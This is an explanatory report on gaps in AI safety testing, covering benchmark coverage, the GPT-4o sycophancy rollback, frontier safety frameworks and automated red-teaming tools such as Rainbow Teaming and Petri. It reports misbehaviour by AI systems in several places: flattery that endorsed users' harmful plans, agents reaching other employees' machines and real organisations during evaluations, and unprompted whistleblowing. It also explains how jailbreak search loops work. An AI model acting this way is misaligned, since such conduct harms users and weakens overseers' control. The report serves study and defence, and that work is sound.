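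The sampling is also more reliable for finding out what kinds of benchmark exist than for estimating percentages. The researchers classified benchmarks in batches, found that new batches stopped revealing new patterns after about 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. The 210 are not a random sample, and Yu and colleagues call their counts "indicative trends". But the main result has plenty of room for error, because the top left box would still hold 71% even if they had put 20 benchmarks there by mistake.

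Testing for known risks is useful, since a new model can easily bring back an old problem, but many of the tests are shallow. In 68% of the benchmarks, the model answers a single message, so they miss problems that develop over a conversation. 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail results, and only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harm.

Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark about American teenagers' mental health to show why failure rates alone aren't enough to compare models' potential harm. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good answer 12.5% of the time. Yet the researchers estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's model was about 14 times greater, mainly because of their rough assumption that 59% of these conversations take place on ChatGPT and 3% on Claude.

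### Languages and social effects

Neither the Code's categories nor the grid would show when a benchmark covers a risk only in English. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, lists 165 (85%) as English-only. Yong, Ermis and colleagues, in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the gap between English and other languages was growing.

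Work on other languages is also concentrated. In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed datasets covering 111 languages. About 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the group with the most digital text and tools, which includes Chinese and French, while 7.7% included one from the group with the least. Toxic language was the most common topic.

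Even a dataset that lists a language may contain little useful material in that language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examined 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, one language at a time. It found nothing about self-harm or sexual content that people had originally written in Hausa or Swahili. In one collection covering ten African languages, translations of policy documents scored 93 for quality in Swahili but 66 in Hausa. The Hausa score was below the collection's own minimum of 70, but its creators released the documents anyway. A model card could still truthfully cite this collection as testing in Hausa.

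A small experiment supports the finding from Singapore's contest that English-only probes can miss weaknesses. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes giving Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, the same 75 harmful requests in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in the other five languages combined, or 9.3% of 375. If the chance of an unsafe answer to each English request had also been 9.3%, the chance of seeing none in 75 independent requests would have been below one in 1,000. The researchers had to set aside requests for copyrighted text, because the model would reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. Counting that failure as good behaviour would have made the model look safer in Yoruba just because it was worse at the language.

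The difference may be smaller elsewhere. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which reports on a joint testing exercise, found that protections in other languages were only slightly weaker than in English, and were weakest against jailbreaks. Onuoha and colleagues cite another 2026 test in which newer commercial models mostly resisted single translated attacks, but attacks spread over several messages still succeeded 42% to 71% of the time. Good test data in these languages is also scarcest for these longer attacks.

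Some effects of AI don't show up in a model's answers. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) checked 186 reports that developers published with their models, and 248 later sources, for seven social impacts. Offensive and otherwise sensitive content received the most consistent attention. Only 8% of the developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Questioning a model wouldn't reveal how much those workers earn or how much electricity its training used, so outsiders depend on the developer to disclose this information. Reporting on environmental impacts fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023.

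Reuel and colleagues rated how detailed the reporting was on a scale from 0 to 3. Outside evaluators averaged 2.64 and developers averaged 0.77, but the method favored the outside evaluators. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each impact, so those studies were nearly certain to discuss it, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every impact it left out. Outside evaluators also focused on American models, followed by Chinese ones, probably because these are the most popular. So popularity can influence which models get tested even when experts choose the questions.

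### Why experts return to the same topics

The evidence is strongest for the reuse of earlier data. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 42.6% took at least some questions from an existing benchmark. A new benchmark that draws on an old one tends to inherit its gaps. Reuse can also make data look more plentiful than it is. Onuoha and colleagues found a Swahili collection of 101,014 labelled texts built from three others already in their audit. Counting it as new would have made the amount of Swahili data look about four times as large.

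Ease of scoring clearly influences the format of benchmarks. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of 445 benchmarks scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match, while only 13.0% used human ratings. It is less clear how much ease of scoring influences which risks people test, because most of these benchmarks were not about safety and nobody recorded the ideas that researchers gave up on. One developer interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that sensitive content gets more attention partly because it is easier to define and measure than other social impacts. This supports the idea that ease of scoring influences the choice of risks, but it is one person's account.

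Requiring annotators to agree could have a similar effect. The developer of a mental health benchmark told Li and colleagues that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. Getting consistent answers took training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling. Developers can avoid that work by dropping the questions people disagree about. Suppose annotators agree on 90% of questions about violent threats and 50% of questions about emotional manipulation. A developer who writes 100 of each and keeps only the agreed ones ends up with 90 about threats and 50 about manipulation. Li and colleagues note that developers often remove borderline cases, but no one seems to have measured which topics lose questions as a result.

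The idea that academic publishing rewards safe, familiar topics is mostly conjecture. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* reports that the number of new safety benchmarks rose by 307% in 2023, around the time GPT-4 came out. Researchers may have been chasing attention or responding to a system that had suddenly become important. Peer reviewers can't have selected everything, because 36% of the benchmarks in the catalogue have appeared only as preprints. A better test would compare how often journals and conferences accept benchmarks on different topics.

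Interviews provide more direct testimony about commercial motives. People from both companies and nonprofits told Reuel and colleagues that offensive output gets attention because it can damage a company's reputation, and one said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because it makes them look bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are.

Shared lists of risks seem a weaker explanation for why researchers have focused on the same topics. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that researchers used between one and 44 risk categories, often with different names for similar harms. Toxic language was still the most common topic, so researchers can converge on a topic without a common list. The EU's Code could change this by giving everyone the same four headings. If benchmark developers adopt them, the gaps that Prandi and colleagues found should shrink, but risks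 outside the Code may become new gaps.

### Saying what a test leaves out

Yu and colleagues recommend that every benchmark state which risks it covers, which it excludes and what kind of use it assumes. By their count, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks do this. For example, the developers of a jailbreak benchmark could state that it tests single messages and leaves out gradual manipulation over a long conversation. Adding such a statement takes almost no effort, and it would stop a company from mistaking a good score for proof that its chatbot is safe for lonely teenagers.

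A statement like this can list only the gaps its writers know about. So Yu and colleagues also recommend more open-ended searching, both by using software that keeps varying its attacks and by letting outsiders submit failures for the next version of a benchmark. They also want safety testers to borrow from other fields, for instance by treating a model's poor performance on unfamiliar data as a safety problem.

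Readers may still miss the warning. Emmerson and colleagues designed their scoreboard so that anyone could trace a score back to the benchmarks behind it, then surveyed 21 people who had tried it. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent. A paragraph about limitations at the end of a paper would probably be less effective. Showing the number of questions next to each score, even when it is zero, might work better, because a row that reads "self-harm, Hausa: 0 questions" is hard to mistake for a pass.

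## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: a failure the company's tests did not look for

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for this tendency, called sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the details. The new version flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and other early signs had shown staff that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly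 users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the problem.

### What each check showed

OpenAI describes four main kinds of check before a release.

| Check | What it looked for | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
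| Expert testers' impressions | Whether the model felt helpful and followed the company's principles | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The company also does red-teaming, but only for its most advanced models and risky new products. It expected this update to be fairly subtle, so it may not have red-teamed the new version.

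OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's written principles for how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Some of the company's researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot. But OpenAI had not turned any of this work into a test in its release process.

OpenAI doesn't fully explain why its tests did not look for this failure, but its threat model may be part of the reason. The tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas a chatbot can flatter a well-meaning user into a bad decision. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but it mostly used those tests to track progress. The company says that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

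The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, but OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in the model's tone and style. Managers had to weigh a vague worry from a few experts against good test results and positive reactions from users. They launched the update, a decision OpenAI now calls "the wrong call".

### The same ratings in training and testing

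In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives scores for them, and gradually learns to write more like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

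The user trial then relied partly on the same buttons. A model that has learned to get a thumbs-up will tend to do well in such a trial, whether or not its answers are good for people.

Suppose each version has 10,000 conversations, and in 1,000 of them the user wants support for a plan that would hurt them. In the other 9,000, 60% of users approve of either version. The old version argues against the harmful plans, and 40% of those users approve of it. The new version praises the plans, and 80% approve of it. Overall, 62% of users approve of the new version and 58% approve of the old one, and the whole difference comes from the conversations where the new version praised harmful plans.

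These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a larger trial might not have helped. It would have measured users' approval more precisely without showing whether the answers deserved it. To find that out, someone other than the user would have to grade the 1,000 answers.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, could block a launch even if the only evidence was a tester's impression and the ratings looked good. The company said it would release some updates to volunteers first and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

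The first of these changes addresses sycophancy directly. The second matters more for the next problem that has no test, but it depends on testers noticing it and managers being willing to delay a popular model. OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help with flattery that people tire of, but not with a chatbot that keeps someone satisfied for months while giving them bad advice.

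### Practitioners who test one message at a time

One failure at one company can't show how common such gaps are. OpenAI was also unusually open about this failure, and companies can't report problems they don't notice.

The interviews in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* suggest that researchers elsewhere leave similar gaps. The 22 interviewees had made or reused collections of red-teaming prompts. Nineteen concentrated on single exchanges, as most safety benchmarks do, and only three worked on longer conversations.

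Interviewees also tended to think about harm to people in general, without considering how an answer might affect a teenager or an older person. None had worked with experts from outside computer science on red-teaming. One said most of his data was about illegal activity because this was "most important and most straightforward". Choosing risks for the second reason also favours those that are easy to recognise over those that do more damage.

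A tester could have caught some of GPT-4o's flattery with single messages, for instance by describing a foolish business plan and asking for an opinion, but single messages would not reveal someone's growing dependence on a chatbot. In its first post, OpenAI attributed the failure partly to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

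The sample limits how far these findings apply. Fifteen of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry, although the researchers had invited 16 people from industry. The researchers found candidates through public text datasets and papers, and invited them in order of downloads, citations and similar measures. The study therefore describes people behind popular public work and can't show what companies test in private. It also doesn't count how many interviewees overlooked particular age groups. Two of the researchers specialise in online safety, particularly for young people, which may have made them more alert to this gap.

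### Which risks get into a company's framework

For the most serious risks, many developers publish a framework that says what they will monitor and what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 of these documents against 65 criteria. Nine of the 12 companies track only two to four areas of risk, usually from the four that the EU's Code singles out, which include cyber attacks and loss of control. Most don't explain why they left other risks out.

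OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk in their plans for catastrophes. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Sycophancy would probably fail the last criterion, because its harms build up slowly and OpenAI could withdraw the update. That is a sensible reason to leave it out of these plans, but another part of the release process then has to test for it, and no part did so in April 2025.

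Requiring good evidence can also keep a risk off the list. Cohere, a Canadian developer, excludes the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, partly because it considers the methods of existing studies immature. If every company waited for better studies before testing, fewer companies would produce such studies.

Stelling and colleagues also criticise the frameworks for focusing mainly on risks that companies have specified in advance. Nine of the 12 frameworks scored zero on commitments to find unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. OpenAI's first framework included a team for adding new categories of risk as they emerged, but the later version that the researchers scored did not.

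These scores measure what companies promise in one document, and a company may search for new risks without mentioning it there. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, one of the 12 assessed. Anthropic has rewritten its framework since the assessment.

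Even a good search for unknown risks might not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI already knew about sycophancy. The company needed a way to turn a known problem into a test that could delay a launch.

### Outside testers choose similar subjects

Many independent testers concentrate on the same severe risks as companies do, though they could fill the gaps that companies leave. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. The tests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyber attacks. The researchers ran 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 that experts assembled, and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area.

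| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

This is useful to anyone worried about weapons, because a criminal can try another model if one refuses. The experts found far more jailbreaks than the random search did, but mostly in the same weak areas. Both searches used the same 67 techniques and the same subjects, so the experts had little chance to find a different kind of failure.

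Timm and colleagues chose these subjects because they include some of the most severe kinds of misuse and because developers have worked hardest on safeguards for them. They reason that a model with weak safeguards here is probably weak elsewhere too, which seems plausible. But a good result here is poor evidence about areas a developer has neglected. The researchers exclude failures other than misuse from their scope, and FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

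Governments have similar priorities. The American government's agreements to test models before release apply to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Britain's AI Security Institute describes its evaluations as covering "security-critical domains" in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The outside tests that OpenAI arranged for GPT-5 covered autonomy, scheming (secretly pursuing a goal that the developer or user did not intend), deception, laboratory planning and cyber attacks. OpenAI says the outside teams use their own methods, which gives them real influence over the probes, but each team studies a particular capability, so a team studying laboratory planning is unlikely to find out that the model encourages a user to leave her husband.

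### When concentrating on catastrophe makes sense

There are good reasons for this concentration. A failure that helps someone make a biological weapon could kill thousands of people, and restoring an earlier version of the model would not undo the harm. Tests for such failures also affect companies' decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. When a company has few specialists and little time before a launch, it can be right to devote most of both to testing for a few terrible outcomes.

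Testers can also divide the work. In 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts to concentrate on risks from the most advanced models. The report says it aims to complement other bodies, such as a United Nations panel, that consider broader concerns. This division works well as long as someone tests for the risks that the others leave out.

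Severity alone doesn't determine which risk matters more, because a small expected harm to each of many people can add up. Suppose a sycophantic update would seriously harm one in a million of 500 million users, or 500 people, and a weapon made with a model's help would kill 100,000. If we count each victim equally, the two risks have the same expected toll when the chance of the weapon is 0.5%. At 5%, the weapon risk is ten times as important, and at 0.05% it is a tenth as important.

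Nobody knows these probabilities with any confidence, and OpenAI doesn't estimate in its two posts how many people the update harmed. Kashmir Hill's article about people whom a chatbot's answers had "sent spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) on the case. The harm may therefore go well beyond annoyance, but a few stories aren't enough to estimate how often it occurs.

Extra probes also reveal less once a risk already has many, so a company's first hundred probes for sycophancy could reveal more than another hundred for weapons. It also matters how quickly people would notice and fix a failure after release. OpenAI took only a few days to notice and fix the one in GPT-4o, which supports leaving some reversible problems for later. A subtler failure that made people slightly more dependent each month might have gone unnoticed for a year.

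Finally, a sycophancy test need not take many resources from the weapons tests. If each answer costs 5 cents and each AI judge's verdict costs 82 cents, the figure in *PentestJudge*, 1,000 probes would cost about $870. Someone would also have to design the test and decide what counts as too agreeable, but that person needn't be a biologist. There is a strong case for concentrating scarce experts on the weapons tests, but it is a poor reason to have no sycophancy test at all.

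Outsiders can't check how companies make these trade-offs. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies they assessed had published estimates of how likely or severe its risk scenarios were, and all 12 scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents did things they shouldn't have. The company was already tracking this kind of risk. Under its framework, it tracks whether models can act autonomously for long periods or undermine safeguards, and the outside tests of GPT-5 had covered autonomy and resistance to oversight.

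The tests often missed the setting in which models were used, because many are designed for a finished model about to reach the public, while staff start using agents inside the company much earlier. A governance document that OpenAI issued in May 2026 applies its risk process to released models, and to internal use only "in some cases". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught incidents like one involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it was seeking a role inside AI companies, but the point about timing is hard to dispute, because a test can't prevent an incident that has already happened.

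OpenAI has since turned some of its own incidents into probes, recreating a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use, with a new monitoring system running. The monitor caught considerably more of the bad actions than the earlier safeguards had, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low severity. In one missed case, an agent connected to other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. Replaying old incidents helps check that a known problem hasn't come back, but it favours failures that someone has already noticed.

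A test can also reveal a problem it wasn't designed to measure. On 3 August, the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another developer had sometimes gone beyond the limits of a routine cyber evaluation, for which the institute had set up simulated networks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models reached real organisations during evaluations. A tester who recorded only whether a model completed its task would have missed these incidents.

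So the incidents mostly involved kinds of behaviour that OpenAI had thought about, but in places or at times that its tests didn't cover well. To be more certain, outsiders would need to know which tests each model had passed before its incident, and whether it had the same tools and access in those tests as during the incident.

### Who decides what outside assessors examine

One response is to let outsiders work inside the company, where they can examine models before the final version. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has its own agreement with OpenAI about what it will examine, so the assessors can influence the choice of subject but aren't free to pursue every problem they find.

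Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will have "scoped rules of access" and will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods people use to control them. They will also examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. This covers the early stages that tests of a finished model miss, but it is still only one kind of failure, the kind Apollo specialises in. Its July assessment of GPT-5.6, listed in its *Scheming research*, was also about deception, scheming and sabotage.

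OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to learn what its staff could not examine.

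Transluce's task is the closest to the problem with GPT-4o. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as the company intends. They will ask how well the tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve). Reviewers doing similar work in early 2025 could have pointed out that no release test measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it.

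## Automated generation: attacks and test scenarios written by AI models

Once someone notices that a test is missing, an AI model can write most of its probes. Automated generation usually runs as a loop in which the generator writes probes, the target (the model under test) answers them, and a judge's scores guide the next round. The generator either receives successful probes as examples or is trained to write more like them.

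The approach goes back to Perez, Huang and colleagues' *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They had a language model continue a numbered list of questions to ask someone, collected half a million questions this way, and put them to a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller model trained to recognise offensive language flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%. The human-written set they used for comparison had 2,598 questions.

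Questions in the human collection were also more often offensive themselves (36%, compared with 2.3% of the generated ones). The generated questions were therefore more useful for showing how the chatbot might insult someone who had asked politely.

### Why the generator repeats itself

Perez and colleagues then trained the generator with the judge's score as its reward. The share of offensive replies rose to over 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" A stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model made the questions more varied, but fewer of them drew offensive replies.

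As a simplified example, suppose a generator writes half its attacks in style A, which works 20% of the time, and half in style B, which works 10% of the time. If it sets the mix for each new round in proportion to each style's successes in the last one, A outnumbers B by two to one after one round and by 32 to one after five. Only about 3% of the attacks are then in style B, although it still works 10% of the time, so the test rarely probes for failures that only style B can expose.

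Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the effect on two fairly small open models. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request, and each attack earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. Training then made an attack more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

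If one attack in 16 succeeds, its advantage is about 3.9 and each failure gets about −0.26, so training pushes the attacker strongly towards the successful attack. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the request. An approach that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of 16, so training will rarely reinforce it, and the formula doesn't reward an attack for being different.

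Tava measured variety by turning each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating the distances between attacks on the same request.

| Run | Variety left after training | First-attempt success before training | First-attempt success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 4% | 85% |
| 2 | 61% | 0% | 58% |
| 3 | 63% | 0% | 77% |

Across the three runs, one family of attacks grew from 14% of successes in the first three rounds to 63% in the last three. In the third run, however, successes ended up spread fairly evenly over four families. Variety still fell just as much, because attacks within each family had become more alike, and a tester who only counted families would have missed that drop.

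Some of the loss of variety may come from the measure, because longer attacks tend to score as more similar and the attacks grew longer. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the loss from 37–39% to 28–32%. Tava also stopped the runs early, after seeing that variety had fallen below the threshold, which could slightly exaggerate the result. In two runs variety rose at first, so a shorter trial might have suggested that the method broadens the search.

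One possible reason the attacks became less varied is that Tava retrained the target between rounds to refuse attacks that had worked, which might have left the attacker with fewer options. Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), compared this set-up with one in which the target never changed. Halfway through, the attacker had kept 89% of its variety against the changing target and 50% against the fixed one. By the end, the figures were 55% and 52%. Retraining the target seems to have delayed the loss of variety but not prevented it.

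In the last few rounds against the changing target, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words. Late in training, attacks with that opening worked 62% of the time, but other attacks still worked 52% of the time, so the attacker was abandoning approaches that were nearly as good. Tava concludes that rewarding only success probably caused this narrowing. The follow-up had only one run per condition and didn't try a different reward, so it can't show whether the reward was the cause.

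The harmful requests in both of Tava's studies came from a fixed list, so every risk kept its share of the probes and only the ways of asking became less varied. When the generator also selects the topics, as it did for Perez and colleagues, some can disappear from the probes entirely.

One remedy is to reward variety as well as success. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set. The attacker then succeeded slightly less often on the kinds of task used in training and more often on unfamiliar ones. With some settings, though, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded, for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

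### Rainbow Teaming: one place for each kind of attack

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, force variety by reserving a place for each kind of attack. Their grid has ten risk categories along one side, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten attack styles along the other, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, the best so far for that combination. The software fills the grid with first attempts and then repeats five steps:

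1. Pick a prompt at random from the grid, and pick a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. Have a model rewrite the prompt twice, once to fit the new cell's risk and once to fit its style.
3. Discard the new prompt if its wording is too close to the original.
4. Send it to the target.
5. Have a judge compare the target's answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt, and keep whichever prompt produced the more unsafe answer.

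The first step sends effort to the places where attacks are failing, which is the reverse of what a success-only reward does. Starting from an existing prompt also helps, since an attack about planning a crime may need only small changes to work for fraud. Two simpler versions of the method, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that never moved prompts between cells, did worse.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked on two of Meta's Llama models, and 98% worked on two other open models. These percentages cover only the 100 prompts that survived out of all those the software tried, so they are weak evidence of how often a typical attack works. When the researchers removed the third step, success on one of the Llama models rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts' similarity score also rose, from 0.42 to 0.79, because the same few effective prompts had spread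 across many cells.

### A small grid and the row it lacks

Suppose a tester has 600 probes to spread over a grid of three risks (fraud, violence and self-harm) and two attack styles (role play and misspellings). A search that rewards only success might converge on fraud with role play, while a grid search could give each of the six cells 100 probes. Suppose also that probes expose a failure 2% of the time in every cell, and at the same rate for questions about medicine doses, which aren't in the grid.

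| | Probes, success-only | Chance of seeing a failure | Probes, grid | Chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with role play | 570 | Over 99.9% | 100 | 86.7% |
| Each of the other five cells | 6 | 11.4% | 100 | 86.7% |
| Medicine doses | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The grid does much better in five cells and slightly worse in the sixth. It has no row for medicine doses, so it wouldn't test them even with a budget of six million probes. A person would have to think of adding that row. There would then be eight cells with 75 probes each, and the chance of seeing a failure would be 78.0% in every cell. For each of the old cells, that is a drop of less than nine percentage points.

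A probe aimed at self-harm could still produce a dangerous dose by accident. But Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before it writes the prompt, so that result would go into the self-harm row, and the finished grid would not show that a row was missing.

Later tools have improved on parts of this. *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that scores well enough instead of one per cell, which preserves several ways of causing the same failure. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which attacks AI agents, covered all nine of its risk categories and all 12 of its attack strategies within its first 500 successful attacks, at an average cost of no more than 10 cents each. Those categories and strategies came with the tool, so this coverage doesn't show whether it can find risks outside them.

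A risk category can stay nearly empty even when researchers have listed it. *StepSafe* (2026) used generated probes to add 512 examples of agents breaking rules to a collection of recorded behaviour. The new examples focused on violations that were rare in the recordings. The share of faulty reporting, for instance, grew almost eightfold. Yet environmental harm and badly written governing rules remained "essentially uncovered". Users of the tool can at least see those two gaps, because the researchers counted examples by category.

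### Petri: a paragraph becomes a conversation

The tools so far mostly look for harmful answers to a single message. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to test how models behave over longer conversations, including while using tools. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to try. An AI auditor invents the user, writes the target model's background instructions, simulates any tools and carries on the conversation. If the target resists, the auditor can go back and try a different approach. A judge model scores the whole conversation for traits such as deception and sycophancy.

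The first release came with 111 seeds, which Anthropic ran on 14 models. The seeds covered sycophancy and encouraging a user's delusions, the sort of behaviour that OpenAI's release tests had not covered six months earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's own model, had the best overall score, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic cautioned that Sonnet often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicated the comparison.

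The most surprising results concerned whistleblowing. Researchers gave models routine office tasks at fictional companies and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Some models tried to report it to outsiders, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm. People had chosen the subject, and Anthropic already knew about the behaviour from testing an earlier model. Petri made it easy to vary the scenario and see which details mattered.

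Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181, and explains how staff develop them. Staff draw ideas from real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. They drop ideas that seem redundant or unlikely to be informative, then try drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily. Experts therefore choose the seeds, and the automation comes afterwards. Trying drafts on older models is a sensible way to check that a seed works, but it could lead staff to discard a seed that tests for a failure only newer models have. Anthropic says it also considers behaviour that may matter only in future models, and it invites outsiders to contribute seeds.

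Anthropic also warns that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could bring out a behaviour, which is "largely arbitrary". Suppose a model deceives users in half of the situations that could bring out deception. If 20 of the 181 seeds create such situations, it deceives users in 5.5% of conversations. With 60 such seeds, the figure is 16.6%, though the model hasn't changed. Comparing models on the same seeds avoids this problem for a single trait. An overall ranking can still change with the mix of seeds, because adding seeds about deception worsens a deceptive model's score more than a sycophantic model's.

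### Making the tests more realistic

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Petri 2.0 tries to reduce this problem with more natural seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes cut how often Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic doesn't know how much the changes reduced suspicions that models didn't state.

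As a side effect of the changes, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's staff read the conversations and found that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among mundane material, so some models never noticed them. The drop could therefore be mistaken for an improvement in safety. When a model misses the opportunity, the probe still counts towards coverage and produces a clean result, even though it hasn't tested whether the model would misbehave.

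In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic says the move should make the results more credible, which is reasonable given that its own models are among those tested. Petri's third version has an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and software a model would have in real use. But users still have to opt in to realism, and the filter for implausible messages is off by default, according to Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*. Many users will probably also run the built-in seeds unchanged, so Anthropic's original choices would shape tests well beyond the company.

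### Bloom: many scenarios for one behaviour

Petri explores model behaviour, while its companion tool Bloom measures how often a behaviour named by a researcher occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. A model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, writes scenarios that might bring it out, simulates the user and the tools in each scenario, and scores the resulting conversations from 1 to 10. The main statistic is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

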